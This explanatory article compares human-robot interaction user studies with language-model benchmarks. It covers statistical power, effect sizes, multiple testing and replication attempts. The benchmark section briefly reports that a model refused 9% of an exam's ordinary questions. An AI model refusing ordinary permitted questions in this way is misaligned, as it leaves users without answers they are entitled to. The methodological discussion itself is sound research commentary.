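# Human-robot interaction user studies as a way to evaluate language models

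## How robots and language models are tested

Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the study of how people perceive, use and respond to robots. HRI researchers usually test a machine with a user study, in which they record the behaviour or opinions of people who interact with the machine or watch it. Developers mostly test language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule and no user involved. The methods differ because HRI researchers mostly want to know how a robot affects people, while benchmark writers want to know what a model can do. Language models now have users too, so the question of how a machine affects people also applies to them.

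### A study with a walking robot

*A Primer for Conducting Experiments in Human–Robot Interaction* (Hoffman and Zhao, 2020) teaches the field's method through an invented example. A roboticist has written an algorithm that lets a mobile robot walk beside a person and adjust its path to theirs. The roboticist shows a video of the robot to five students in the campus cafeteria and asks whether they would trust it to be safe. Four say yes. The roboticist can conclude almost nothing from this, because saying yes to a video is different from trusting a robot that is walking beside you, the students may want to please the person asking, and five people is a very small sample. The roboticist also didn't compare the robot with anything, so there is no way to tell whether 80% is a good result.

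A proper study starts with a comparison. For example, a roboticist might predict that people will trust a robot more when it runs an adaptive algorithm than when it runs a standard one. Trust is a construct, an abstract idea that nobody can measure directly, so the roboticist has to measure something that stands for it, such as answers to a questionnaire or how often people glance at the robot to check that it is following. Careful researchers write down the hypothesis, the number of participants and the statistical test before they collect any data, and many now register that plan publicly. This makes it harder to look at the results and then choose a hypothesis that fits them. Researchers also write a script for the session, detailed enough to tell the experimenter when to point at the robot, and test it on a few volunteers.

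Researchers often recruit students. In *From Characterising Three Years of HRI to Methodology and Reporting Recommendations*, Baxter, Kennedy and colleagues (2016) reviewed all 101 full papers from the 2013, 2014 and 2015 meetings of the field's main conference, 96 of which contained a study. Excluding studies of children and the elderly, 87% of those that gave participants' ages drew on university populations. About three quarters of the 96 studies took place in a laboratory, and most had fewer than 20 people per condition. Only five had participants interact with the robot in more than one session. In roughly a quarter, a hidden person controlled some or all of the robot while participants believed it was autonomous, a setup called Wizard-of-Oz. The review gives a fair picture of typical studies at the time, though it is a decade old and covers a single conference, and longer studies may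 well have gone to journals.

The participant signs a consent form, hears a scripted introduction and walks with the robot, which runs an algorithm chosen at random. The claim that the algorithm caused a difference depends on this random choice. If participants chose the algorithm themselves, or if the experimenter ran one in the mornings and the other in the afternoons, a difference in trust could come from the people or the time of day. Experimenters can also reveal the result they hope for through small cues in their behavior, so ideally the experimenter in the room does not know which algorithm is running. After the walk, the participant fills in the questionnaire. The experimenter then debriefs them by explaining the study's purpose, disclosing any deception and asking whether they suspected anything.

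In a between-subjects design, half the volunteers walk with the adaptive robot, the other half walk with the standard one, and the researcher compares the groups. In a within-subjects design, every volunteer walks with both. This needs fewer people, because an anxious participant is anxious on both walks and the anxiety cancels out of the comparison. But the order of the walks can affect the results, since people may trust the second robot more simply because they have got used to walking with robots. Researchers usually start half the participants on each version to correct for this.

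HRI borrowed all this from psychology because it studies how people respond to robots. An engineer can measure a robot's stopping distance twenty times and get much the same number, but two people who walk with the same robot differ in how nervous they are, what mood they are in and how polite they want to be. Psychologists already had ways to handle such differences, including random assignment, control conditions and validated questionnaires. Psychology also supplied theories about how people respond to one another, which HRI researchers could try out on machines. Hoffman and Zhao wrote their primer for the many robot builders who have no training in experiments. The University of Chicago's *Lab 1*, a class exercise in designing a robot study, still used the primer as its main reference in spring 2026.

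In *Effect confirmed, patient dead*, a reply to the primer, Fischer (2020) objects that a narrow experimental method fails to capture how interaction works. The same signal from a robot may mean different things to different people in different settings, and Fischer thinks the push for replicable results makes field studies nearly impossible. The objection has some force, because researchers can control noise and bystanders in a laboratory but not in a shopping mall, and people who trust a robot in an empty corridor may not trust it as much in the mall. Hoffman and Zhao treat this as a trade-off and suggest testing the same idea online, in the laboratory and in the field. This is sensible advice, but few teams have the money to follow it.

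### Reading the result

Hoffman and Zhao use a made-up result to show how to report a study. It has 104 people in two groups, average trust ratings of 5.64 for the adaptive robot and 4.86 for the standard one, and a p-value of .013. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the algorithm had no effect and only chance determined who ended up in which group. Here that probability is about 13 in a thousand. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below .05. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the hypothesis is wrong.

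Nor does a p-value show whether the difference is big enough to care about. For that, researchers report an effect size. The common one is Cohen's d, the difference between the two group means divided by their common standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely individual ratings spread:

d = (5.64 − 4.86) / 1.55 ≈ 0.50

The adaptive group's average rating was half a standard deviation higher than the other group's. With enough participants, a gain of 0.1 points on a seven-point scale could have a p-value of .001 and still make no practical difference.

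Statistical power is the probability that a study gives a significant result when an effect of a given size exists. With 15 people in each of two groups and a true effect of d = 0.50, power is .26, so about three out of four such studies would miss the effect. Groups of that size were common in the papers that Baxter and colleagues counted.

A large study can still lack construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. For example, a researcher who treats standing close to the robot as a sign of trust may be measuring curiosity, since people also step closer to get a better look. Researchers can ask about trust directly in a questionnaire, but people adjust their answers to look good, and filling in a form is unlike what they do with robots in ordinary life. Hoffman and Zhao recommend using both behavioral measures and questionnaires, and warn that the results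 sometimes conflict.

The last check is to repeat the study. In a direct replication, a second laboratory follows the original as closely as it can, using the same robot model, script and questionnaire with new participants. A conceptual replication tests the same hypothesis with different materials, such as whether people also trust a suitcase-carrying robot more when it adapts to its owner's pace. A failed direct replication casts doubt on the original finding, but a failed conceptual one is harder to interpret, because the hypothesis may be false or the new robot may be a bad test of it. Baxter and colleagues pointed out that HRI studies are hard to repeat, since the robots are often rare or expensive and teams seldom share their software. They knew of no published evidence on how HRI findings replicate, but they expected results much like psychology's. In psychology, a large project had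 repeated 100 studies, 97 of which originally reported significant results, and got significant results in 36%.

### How a benchmark scores a model

A benchmark needs little of this setup. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), for example, presents 2,500 difficult questions by experts in mathematics, the natural sciences, the humanities and other subjects. Each question has one known answer. Most ask for a short exact answer (76% of the 2,158 questions that need no image, according to *ReThinker*, 2026), and the rest are multiple choice. The tester gives each question to the model, software compares the final answer with the key, and the score is the percentage correct. The tester doesn't have to recruit participants and can put the same questions to a new model the day it comes out.

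Scores on this exam have risen very quickly. In early 2025 the leading models scored less than 10%, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). *ReThinker* reports about 25% for a later model, Grok-4. In 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 53%, the highest score recorded up to then, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026). Anthropic announced an upgraded version of that model in November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

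The rise in scores is real, but the early and later scores are not quite comparable. The early scores were low partly because Phan and colleagues tried each question on the leading models of the day and rejected it if they got it right. Testers also have to choose how to score refusals. Claude Fable 5 refused to answer 9% of the exam's questions. Across several benchmarks, it ranked well when testers let another model answer in its place and dropped sharply when they counted a refusal as a failure.

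Construct validity is a problem here too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 of the exam's physics questions, chosen because they require several steps of reasoning. In 16 of them the official answer was wrong or physically impossible, so a model would have to give a wrong answer to get the mark. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One, on metal fatigue, assumes a limit of ten million loading cycles where one million is an equally standard choice, so a model that picks one million loses the mark however well it reasons. The rate of 16 in 99 can't be generalized to the whole exam, since the reviewers looked at only one kind of question in one subject.

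### Outputs, exchanges and effects

A language model's "behaviour" can mean three things: the text it returns for a given input, the exchange in which a user prompts it, interprets its reply and responds, or its effect on what the user believes, decides or does. *Evaluating LLMs in Experiential Context* (Dierk, Healey and Dogan, 2025) illustrates a similar division with a writer who uses a model to help with a short story. An evaluator could grade the passages the model produces, or watch the writer prompt, reject, rephrase and edit. They could also ask whether the writer finished with a better story, or finished sooner, than without the model.

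Humanity's Last Exam tests only a model's outputs. Paying people to grade a model's stories has the same limitation, since the graders judge text rather than use the model for their own purposes. Some newer benchmarks include an exchange. *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 46 puzzles, each a short, seemingly paradoxical story with a hidden explanation. A model had 20 rounds in which to ask yes-or-no questions or propose a solution. Without asking questions, none of the six solved a single puzzle; with questions, the best solved 30.4%. An ordinary question-and-answer test would have missed that ability. But the other party in the exchange was a second language model that had been given the solution, whereas a person who needs help usually does not know the answer and may not know what to ask.

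A user study can record the exchange, its effect on participants, and the model's outputs, though it captures outputs only for what participants happen to type. It is therefore a poor way to survey everything a model can do, but it is good at showing where the three kinds of evidence disagree. Dierk and colleagues describe a study of a tool that helps researchers think up research questions. One design made users feel more creative, while another produced the questions that they rated as more creative. A researcher who had collected only the ratings, or only the feelings, would have chosen one design without knowing that the two measures conflicted.

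Many user studies of language models resemble HRI studies. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a template for documenting evaluations of systems that people use, takes as its example a test of AngleKindling, a tool that suggests angles for news stories. Twelve professional journalists each tried AngleKindling and an older tool in sessions of up to an hour, and the researchers varied the order to offset learning. They counted how many usable angles each tool gave, asked how demanding the work felt and interviewed the journalists about what went wrong. The interviews revealed reasons for the tool's failures that the ratings could not have shown. However, single sessions with twelve people can reveal little about small differences between tools, and nothing about what happens once the novelty wears off.

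A user study that takes a year to plan, run and publish may also describe a model that its users have already replaced, since the best score on a hard exam can rise from below 10% to 53% in under two years. Repeating the study on the new model means finding and paying new participants, whereas rerunning a benchmark costs little. Dierk and colleagues examined 23 papers on language models from a leading conference on human-computer interaction and found that such studies tend to evaluate a single model and do not always report how the researchers worded its prompts. Ma and colleagues nonetheless want more evaluation in real-world settings, and others have since argued for testing models with people before release.

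## A robot-trust finding that vanished in larger samples

In 2021 Ullman, Aladia and Malle tried to replicate one of their own experiments on trust in robots. They doubted the original result because the study had only 42 participants and therefore little statistical power. Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara's *Crisis Ahead?* (2022), a review of replicability in HRI, reports that the team ran three follow-ups: a direct replication with the same robot and 200 people, a conceptual replication with a different robot and 140 people, and an online version with 396 people. All three failed to reproduce most of the original results, and the team concluded that their main finding must have been a false positive, meaning a statistically significant result where there is no real effect.

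The original study was probably either *The effect of perceived involvement on trust in human-robot interaction* (2016) or *Human-robot trust: Just a button press away* (2017), two early papers that Brown University lists among Malle's publications. Judging by the titles, it tested whether people trust a robot more when they feel involved in what it does, even if they only press a button. The idea is plausible, so a significant result in its favor would have given readers little reason to be suspicious.

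Ullman and colleagues ran the replications themselves, so they could hardly blame the failure to repeat their finding on another laboratory's procedural mistakes. Their direct replication is the most informative of the three, since the 140-person study alone would have left open that the effect depends on which robot people meet. Gunes, Broz and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Human-Robot Interaction*, treat finding such conditions as the purpose of varying a study's methods. The online study similarly leaves open that the effect depends on being in the same room as the robot, since none of its participants were. Researchers have retested few other robot findings this thoroughly.

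### What 42 people can show

Imagine a simple study in which 21 people meet one robot, 21 meet another, and everyone rates how far they trust the robot they met. (Ullman and colleagues' own design may have been more complicated.) Even if the two robots were identical, the group averages would differ a little because of who happened to land in which group. The typical size of that chance difference, in units of Cohen's d, is about √(2/n), where n is the number of people in each group:

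√(2/21) ≈ 0.31

A difference is significant at the .05 level when it is at least about twice its standard error. For 42 people, the exact threshold is 2.02 × 0.31 ≈ 0.62, so an observed difference of 0.3 or 0.5 would not be significant in this study, even if it matched the true difference.

If the true difference is 0.5, conventionally a medium effect, the observed differences from many repeats of the study would scatter around 0.5, and only about 35% would exceed 0.62. That percentage is the study's power. If the true difference is 0.2, a small effect, power is about 10%.

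The teams that do get a significant result will report an exaggerated difference. When the true difference is 0.2, significant results in the right direction average nearly 0.8, about four times the true value. Roughly one significant result in twenty favors the robot that people actually trust less. Leichtmann and colleagues call the exaggeration by its usual name, the winner's curse. It would distort the evidence less if journals published everything, because the many small and null results would bring the average down, but journals prefer significant results and authors often don't submit the others.

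An inflated estimate can also make the next study too small. A team that plans a follow-up around a reported effect of 0.8 will calculate that it needs 26 people per group. If the true effect is 0.2, that follow-up has only about 11% power. If it doesn't find the effect, nobody can tell whether the original finding was wrong or the follow-up was too small.

Low power also makes a significant result less believable, because it raises the share of significant results that are false. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas about robots, of which 200 are true with an effect of 0.5, and each study has 42 people. The 200 true ideas yield about 70 significant results and the 800 false ones about 40, so a bit over a third of the significant results are false. If the true effects are only 0.2, the true ideas yield about 20 significant results, and two thirds of all the significant results are false.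 With 80% power, the share would be a fifth. People often describe this loosely. Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022) write in *Have I Got the Power?* that an underpowered study has a higher chance of reaching significance, which isn't right for a single test. If there is no effect, the chance of a significant result is 5% whatever the sample size, and if there is one, a smaller study is less likely to find it.

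The figure of 80% is a convention that Bartlett and colleagues trace to the statistician Jacob Cohen, who thought a 5% risk of a false positive and a 20% risk of a missed effect made a reasonable balance. The number of people that it takes is roughly

n per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance, in units of the typical chance difference, and 0.84 is the extra margin that lets a study exceed that threshold 80% of the time. For d = 0.5, the formula gives 63 people per group, and the exact calculation gives 64, or 128 in all. For d = 0.2, the formula gives about 390 per group, or nearly 800 in all. Because d is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

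The same sums show how much the three follow-ups could have found, if each compared two groups of equal size:

| Participants | Smallest significant d | Power if true d = 0.5 | Power if true d = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 42 | 0.62 | 35% | 10% |
| 140 | 0.33 | 84% | 22% |
| 200 | 0.28 | 94% | 29% |
| 396 | 0.20 | over 99% | 51% |

If the true effect were 0.5, the chance that all three follow-ups would miss it is below one in 10,000. If it were 0.2, they would all miss it about 27% of the time. On these assumptions, the follow-ups nearly rule out a medium effect, but the original result could still have been an overestimate of a small one, so it is a little too strong to conclude that it must have been a false positive. The difference between a small effect and none matters little to someone designing a robot. With an effect of 0.2, a person picked at random from the more trusting group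 would give a higher rating than a person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

### Five tests in one study

A false positive doesn't require anyone to have done anything wrong, since a single honest test of a false idea produces one 5% of the time. But HRI studies seldom stop at a single test. A participant might rate a robot's trustworthiness, likeability, intelligence and safety while a camera records how close they stand to it. If the robot's new feature affects none of these five measures, and the measures are independent of one another, the chance that at least one comes out significant is

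1 − (1 − 0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.23

So 23% of such studies would have at least one significant result to report. With 20 measures, the figure is 64%. In practice, ratings from the same people are correlated, since someone who likes a robot will probably also call it intelligent, and this lowers both figures somewhat. Leichtmann and colleagues point out that a researcher could present almost any new robot feature as an improvement by testing it against enough criteria.

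Researchers can also add tests after collecting the data. Leichtmann and colleagues imagine a researcher who finds no overall effect, tries one subgroup after another, and ends up with an effect that holds only for men over 52 living in Upper Austria. A reader who sees only that final result can't correct for the earlier tests. An earlier meta-analysis by Leichtmann and Nitsch of studies on how close people let robots come found many tests with several predictors, and it was sometimes unclear whether the researchers had reported all their results.

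The simplest correction is to divide the .05 threshold by the number of tests, so that each of five tests has to reach .01. This restores the 5% limit for the study as a whole but reduces power. In the 42-person study, the chance of detecting a medium effect on any one measure falls from 35% to about 15%, and raising it to 80% would take about 95 people per group. Some statisticians want a threshold of .005 for all new findings, which would take nearly 110 per group. A solution that needs fewer participants is to name one main measure before collecting any data and treat the other four as leads for later studies.

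### How many people robot studies use

Leichtmann and colleagues gathered nine recent meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies on one subject. Four of them give a median sample size:

| Subject | Studies | Median participants | Power at d = 0.5, two equal groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal space around robots | 27 | 37 | 32% |
| Children's trust in robots | 20 | 29 | 25% |
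| Design of robots for work | 81 | 22 | 20% |
| Unease at humanlike robots | 49 | 21 | 19% |

In a fifth, on robots that help with cognitive training, about three quarters of the studies had fewer than 20 people.

The last column is too pessimistic for any of these studies that used a within-subjects design. If a person's two ratings correlate at 0.5, a within-subjects study needs 34 people for 80% power at d = 0.5, while a between-subjects study needs 128. With 21 people, the within-subjects study has nearly 60% power. But most of the meta-analyses found that effects in HRI are small to moderate. Social psychology, which studies many of the same things, has an average effect equivalent to a d of about 0.43, and that average comes from a literature biased toward large results. A typical between-subjects robot study is therefore likely to miss the effect it was designed to detect.

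Few authors seem to have checked whether their samples were large enough. Bartlett and colleagues found 68 papers from HRI 2020 and RO-MAN 2019 that reported an experiment comparing at least two conditions with human participants. Five of them, all from HRI 2020, mentioned a power analysis. In two of those five, the researchers did the calculation after the study, too late to change the sample size. If they based it on the effect they had just observed, as is common, it also added no information beyond the p-value. In the other three papers, which covered five studies, the researchers did the calculation in advance. Four of those studies recruited more people than the calculation called for, while the fifth had 49 people and a stated requirement of "<250".

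A power analysis is only as reliable as the effect size it assumes. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), a study of how people adjust their trust in automation from moment to moment, assumed a large effect and calculated that it needed 51 people. It recruited 75, far more than most of the studies in the meta-analyses, but 75 may still be too few if the effect is small. A team with no earlier evidence can make almost any sample it can recruit look sufficient by assuming a large enough effect. Leichtmann and colleagues therefore advise researchers without prior information to expect a small effect.

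Sample sizes show some signs of improvement. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) reviewed 53 studies of whether unease about humanlike agents affects people's trust in them. Only 14 had fewer than 50 people, so most were larger than the typical study in the older meta-analyses, though only seven justified their sample size with a power analysis. The comparison is rough because some of the agents appeared on a screen or in virtual reality, which makes them easier to show to many people than a robot. Some robot studies are still small. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) had 30 participants from a research university, 23 of them men.

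### The dispute over field studies

Hoffman and Zhao call for adequate power in their primer, which comes to 64 people per condition in its worked example. The primer's made-up result, with 104 people in two groups, falls somewhat short of this. Fischer bases a complaint about field studies on the figure of 64. Many workplaces have fewer employees than that, school classes have 20 to 30 children, and care homes have small units. Shopping malls have plenty of people, but so much else is going on that researchers would have to record and analyze hundreds of interactions to detect the effect of one change to a robot.

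The sample-size formula supports her point about the shopping mall. Cohen's d gets smaller when people's behavior varies more. If noise, crowds and hurry double the spread, an effect of 0.5 in the laboratory becomes 0.25 in the mall, and the required sample rises from 64 per group to about 250.

Fischer also doubts that larger laboratory studies would be worth the resources, since they tie up a robot, assistants and a room for months. Volunteers tend to be interested in new technology, know they are safe, and have set aside time to meet a robot, whereas people in a mall are busy with something else. She compares a laboratory finding to a protein that blocks a virus in a dish, which is useful to know but is not yet a treatment. She argues that many controlled HRI findings would not carry over to other people and tasks anyway, because researchers don't yet understand interaction well enough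 to predict when a finding should carry over. She would not make replicability the field's priority, and she could not think offhand of any HRI study with 64 people per condition, though she could think of many studies the field had learned from.

The Ullman replications appeared soon afterwards. With 200 people in the direct replication, they show that a laboratory can reach such numbers when a team decides that a question is worth it. They also show that a finding from a small sample can disappear in a larger one. The original finding failed when more people were tested with the same robot, so the failure wasn't due to people behaving differently in a laboratory than in a mall. There was probably little or no effect to carry over to the mall.

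Fischer is right that requiring 64 participants per condition in every study would shut out much valuable work, but small comparisons are still unreliable. If a field study tests a robot's new greeting on 20 care-home residents and reports p = .04, the effect is at least as likely to be exaggerated as in a laboratory study of the same size, and probably more likely, because the setting is noisier. Such a study is much better used to observe what residents do with the robot, including behavior that no one hypothesized. To compare two greetings, researchers can have each resident meet both, or run the same protocol in several care homes and pool the results.

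Bartlett and colleagues propose a compromise that both sides could probably accept. They think reviewers shouldn't reject every underpowered study, since some groups, such as very old people, are hard to recruit and a small study can prepare the way for a larger one. They ask authors to report the power, explain why they could not recruit more people, and word their conclusions to match. In their example, a study with 30 people per group finds that a robot tutor teaches better than a human one, with a p-value of .03 but a power of only about .475. Researchers with this result should write that the robot may teach better and that the true effect may be smaller than the one they found. Sample size is also an ethical issue, because people give up their time to take part. An ethics committee can fairly ask whether a study is large enough to learn anything from them, especially if they are children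 or otherwise vulnerable.

### Counting people and counting outputs

A developer can put the same prompt to a language model 10,000 times overnight, which removes some of the problems above. A model that scores 53% on an exam of 2,500 questions has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points from the choice of questions. In a user study with 42 people, if half follow the model's advice, the margin is about 15 points. A study of that size could detect a difference between two models only if people followed one much more often than the other.

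Researchers can't get around this by having each participant produce more data. Suppose 42 people each rate 20 of a chatbot's replies, which makes 840 ratings. Some people are generous and some are harsh, so ratings from the same person resemble one another. If they correlate at 0.3, the number of independent ratings that the 840 are worth is

840 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 125

With higher correlations, the effective sample size falls further, toward 42. An analysis that treats the 840 ratings as independent will produce p-values that are much too small. The same reasoning applies to the machines. A study of 1,000 people who all use one chatbot provides a lot of evidence about how people respond to that chatbot but little about chatbots in general, just as a trust effect found with one robot may not appear with another.

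Language model outputs are easy to generate in large numbers, and with large samples even trivial differences become statistically significant. Bartlett and colleagues see the same problem in online HRI studies with hundreds or thousands of participants. With 50,000 outputs from each of two models, even a difference of d = 0.02 would probably be significant. Reporting effect sizes helps with this. An experimenter can also reword the prompt and run everything again in minutes, so they are more likely than in a study with people to find something just by trying many variations. Fixing the prompts in advance helps with that problem.

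At least one other field has the habits that Leichtmann and colleagues describe in HRI. Collins read hundreds of papers reporting experiments on how people make decisions with the help of AI and other algorithms, and concluded in *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* that the field was carrying on as though psychology's replication crisis had never happened. This is one reader's impression and not a count, but the statistical limits of small samples are the same whether participants are using a robot or a chatbot.

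User studies are weakest at ruling out rare events. Suppose that 42 people each have one session with a chatbot and it never gives dangerous advice. The true rate could still be well above zero. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice in a fraction p of sessions, the chance of seeing none in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with having seen nothing:

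p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a study of n sessions records no incidents, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the incident rate at about 3/n. For 42 sessions the limit is about 7%, so a chatbot that gave dangerous advice to one user in fifteen could complete the study without an incident. If the rate were one in 1,000 sessions, the study would have a 96% chance of recording no incidents, yet a service with a million sessions a day would produce about 1,000 cases daily. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 sessions without an incident.

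Comparing two rare rates takes even more participants. If a developer believes an update has cut dangerous advice from 2% of sessions to 1%, a study needs about 2,300 people on each version to confirm the drop with 80% power.

By the same formula, a problem that affects 10% of sessions has a nearly 99% chance of turning up at least once in 42 sessions. The twelve journalists who tried a tool for suggesting news angles would probably have run into any fault that affects a quarter of its users. A few dozen people are enough to find the common ways a system confuses or misleads them, but not to measure precisely how common each one is.

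For rare outputs, a developer can run the 3,000 sessions by machine at little cost, but the bound then applies only to the kind of prompts the machine sent. If real users phrase things differently, leave out details or keep arguing after a refusal, the rate among them may be higher, and more automated runs of the same prompts won't reveal it. Automated runs also can't show what a person would do with the dangerous advice. To study that, researchers can search for an example by machine and then, with suitable precautions, show it to all 42 participants, who would be unlikely to encounter one by chance.

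## Attempts to repeat robot experiments in other laboratories

Ullman and colleagues repeated their own trust experiment with the original robot. Most other teams that have tried to repeat HRI studies were repeating someone else's and had to change something, usually the robot, which makes their failures to replicate the results harder to interpret.

### A baseline that failed

Irfan, Kennedy and colleagues (2018), in *Social Psychology and Human-Robot Interaction*, set out to learn whether people work differently when a robot is watching. Psychologists have long held that an audience makes people faster at easy tasks and worse at hard ones, an effect called social facilitation. The team wanted to compare two robots, NAO and Pepper, but first needed baselines for people working alone and with a human observer in the room.

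In the first attempt, 25 people worked alone and 20 had an observer. They matched colored shapes on a tablet for up to 200 rounds, then listened to a two-minute account of a fictional country and answered eight questions about it. After 75 rounds a button labeled "Give up" appeared, and the team expected people to press it less when someone was watching. None of the measures differed significantly between the groups. People with an observer matched the first 75 shapes in 110.6 seconds, compared with 117.7 for people working alone (p = .35).

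For the second attempt, with 31 people, the team moved the observer closer and gave participants a reason to cheat. Participants had five minutes to add up sets of three two-digit numbers on a laptop, earning £0.20 per correct answer. A supposed bug displayed each answer in advance in a pop-up, which the experimenter asked them to close without looking. The team counted a round as cheating if someone left the pop-up open for more than 0.8 seconds and then gave the right answer in under five seconds. By that measure, people cheated in 24.4% of rounds with the observer facing them across the table and in 22.1% of rounds alone. Oddly, those who worked alone reported feeling more observed. Taking part in a study may be enough to make people feel watched, in which case nobody was alone in the sense the theory requires.

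With no effect of a human observer, the team saw no point in continuing and never ran the robots. Its result is therefore a failure to repeat a finding from psychology, and it leaves open whether any earlier robot experiment was wrong. It isn't strong evidence against social facilitation either. The difference in shape-matching time had a t-statistic of 0.948, which converts to

d = 0.948 × √(1/25 + 1/20) ≈ 0.28

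The observed effect is in the predicted direction and within the range of average effects, 0.03 to 0.36, that Irfan and colleagues quote from a meta-analysis of 241 studies. If the true effect is 0.2, a study with 45 people has about a 10% chance of detecting it. In the shape task, people working alone got 98% of their answers right, so an observer could hardly have improved their accuracy.

The meta-analysis gives better grounds for doubt. In 96 of the 241 studies, the experimenter stayed in the room during the "alone" condition. The evidence that an audience slows people down on hard tasks also looks vulnerable to publication bias. A common rule of thumb is that it should take at least 5k + 10 unpublished null results to make a pooled finding non-significant, where k is the number of published effects. Here k is 54, so the threshold is 280, but 160 null results would be enough to make the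 finding non-significant.

Irfan and colleagues advise HRI researchers to reproduce a psychological effect with people before looking for it with robots. This is good advice, because if the team had skipped the human observer and found that a robot made no difference, it might have concluded that people don't treat robots as an audience, even though people in the same room didn't respond measurably to a human audience either.

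### Changing the machine

People tend to be polite when they have to give an opinion face to face. According to the "computers are social actors" hypothesis, they are also polite to machines, so they should rate a computer too highly when the computer itself asks for the rating. Earlier studies had given mixed results. Leichtmann and Nitsch tested the idea with 107 people in three groups, who had a short conversation with a humanoid robot and then rated both the robot and the conversation. The researchers found no significant politeness effect.

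A humanoid robot is a stronger social cue than a computer, and the sample was larger than the original one, so the effect should have been easier to find. That makes this failed conceptual replication more informative than most. But the 107 participants were split into three groups of about 36, and comparing two groups of that size gives about 55% power for a medium effect and 13% for a small one. The result is evidence against a large politeness effect, but the study could easily have missed a small one. People may also have been polite to computers at first and stopped as they got used to them.

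The review *Crisis Ahead?* describes another failure to reproduce a result. Wijnen and colleagues (2020) repeated an experiment with 38 people, using a virtual-reality version of the original robot. The original result may have been wrong, people may respond differently to a simulated robot, or the sample may have been too small, since two groups of 19 would detect a medium effect only about a third of the time. Laboratories could test the same robot cheaply by sharing a simulation. To find out whether this works, researchers would do better to start with an effect that is already well established with the physical robot, because a failure would then more likely be due to the simulation.

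### A robot as a partner in a reaction-time task

Suppose a person presses a left-hand key when a red light appears and a right-hand key when a green one appears. The lights can appear on either side of the screen, and the person should ignore the side, but people still respond faster when the light is on the same side as the correct key. Psychologists call this the Simon effect. It usually disappears if the person has only the left key and responds only to red. The effect returns if a second person joins and responds to green with the right key, even though the first person's job hasn't changed. Many psychologists interpreted this joint Simon effect as a sign that people automatically keep track of a partner's task along with their own. If it also appears when a robot replaces the second person, people may be treating the robot as a partner.

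Strait, Lier and colleagues (2020), in *A three-site reproduction of the Joint Simon Effect with the NAO robot*, ran the task in Germany, in the US Midwest and on the Mexico–US border. The samples were 47, 51 and 72 people, and the effect appeared at every site. Samples of this size are less of a concern here than in a study of trust ratings, because the comparison is within-subjects and each person responds many times. The team also had a hypothesis about how people perceive the robot, but lost the data for it at two sites.

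This is probably the best evidence so far that an HRI result can hold up across laboratories and populations, though what the result means is less certain. Dolk, Hommel and colleagues (2013), in *The (Not So) Social Simon Effect*, argue that the effect doesn't require a partner in the second seat. On their account, any sufficiently noticeable event nearby can bring the effect back by giving people a reference point, so that they think of their own key as the left one. Puffe, Dittrich and Klauer (2017), in *The influence of the Japanese waving cat on the joint spatial compatibility*, followed up that work with a waving cat figurine. Gunes and colleagues add that Strait's team found no sign of a stronger effect when people saw the robot as more of an agent. That fits Dolk's account a little better, since people who were tracking a partner's task would presumably do so more if the partner seemed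 to act on purpose. Repeating the same task won't settle whether the effect depends on a partner, but replacing the robot with a noisy object might.

The study also tested whether laboratories could share a robot experiment without sending staff. *Can we Reproduce it?*, by Lier, Lücking and colleagues, describes the software behind this approach. The researchers write a "recipe" that fixes the exact version of each component, then combine the recipes into a description of the whole system. A server in the second laboratory uses this description to build and start the same software. A program in a web browser guides the participant through the trials, triggers the robot's actions and records the responses, so the experimenter has few chances to depart from the script.

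Lier, Meyer zu Borgsen and colleagues (2021), in *Reproducibility in Human-Robot Interaction Research*, describe a test in two laboratories, one in Bielefeld and one in Indiana. The person repeating the experiment had to come from outside the project and start with only an online manual. The team reports that a research assistant with no experience of robotics succeeded. However, the team had planned for repetition from the start and both laboratories had the right robot, and few older experiments have either advantage.

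### Successful repeats

Bejarano and Williams (2024) repeated a study of trust in groups of robots, where it isn't always obvious whom a person is trusting because one identity may speak through several bodies. Williams had worked on the original study and suspected that the robots' apparent gender might have influenced the results. The repeat controlled for gender, and answers from 189 online participants confirmed the main findings. This makes it much less likely that gender explains the original results, which a direct replication could not have shown. The repeat does not show how people would behave in a room with the robots.

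Several other successes also come from teams that overlap with the original ones. In *Building Long-Term Human–Robot Relationships*, Laban, Kappas and colleagues (2023) studied people who talked about themselves to a robot over time, and in 2025 a team led by Laban reported that the findings held for informal caregivers. An original team knows details that never made it into the paper, such as how long the robot waits before speaking, so it is more likely to recreate the conditions, but it may also repeat its own mistakes. Even so, a team that repeats its own work doesn't always confirm it, as the robot-trust replications showed.

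Researchers have also repeated some robot studies in new places and with new populations. *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition* reports that two interactive experiments, one on gaze following and one on the effects of sharing an experience, were successfully repeated across laboratories and cultures. Gunes and colleagues describe a European repeat of a study in which researchers hide a car's driver so that pedestrians think the car is self-driving. As in earlier work elsewhere, pedestrians' responses depended on the size of their group. People in an online version were less inclined to believe that the car was driving itself, so online studies of this kind may underestimate people's reactions on a street.

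Gunes and colleagues also mention a replication that was useful even though it partly failed. In the first study, a robot seemed more socially present to adults when it had a system for joint attention, which coordinates where the robot looks with where the person looks. A second study found the same effect among adults who watched the interaction online, but not among children who interacted with the robot. Designers of robots for children learned from this not to rely on the effect.

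### Why robot studies are hard to repeat

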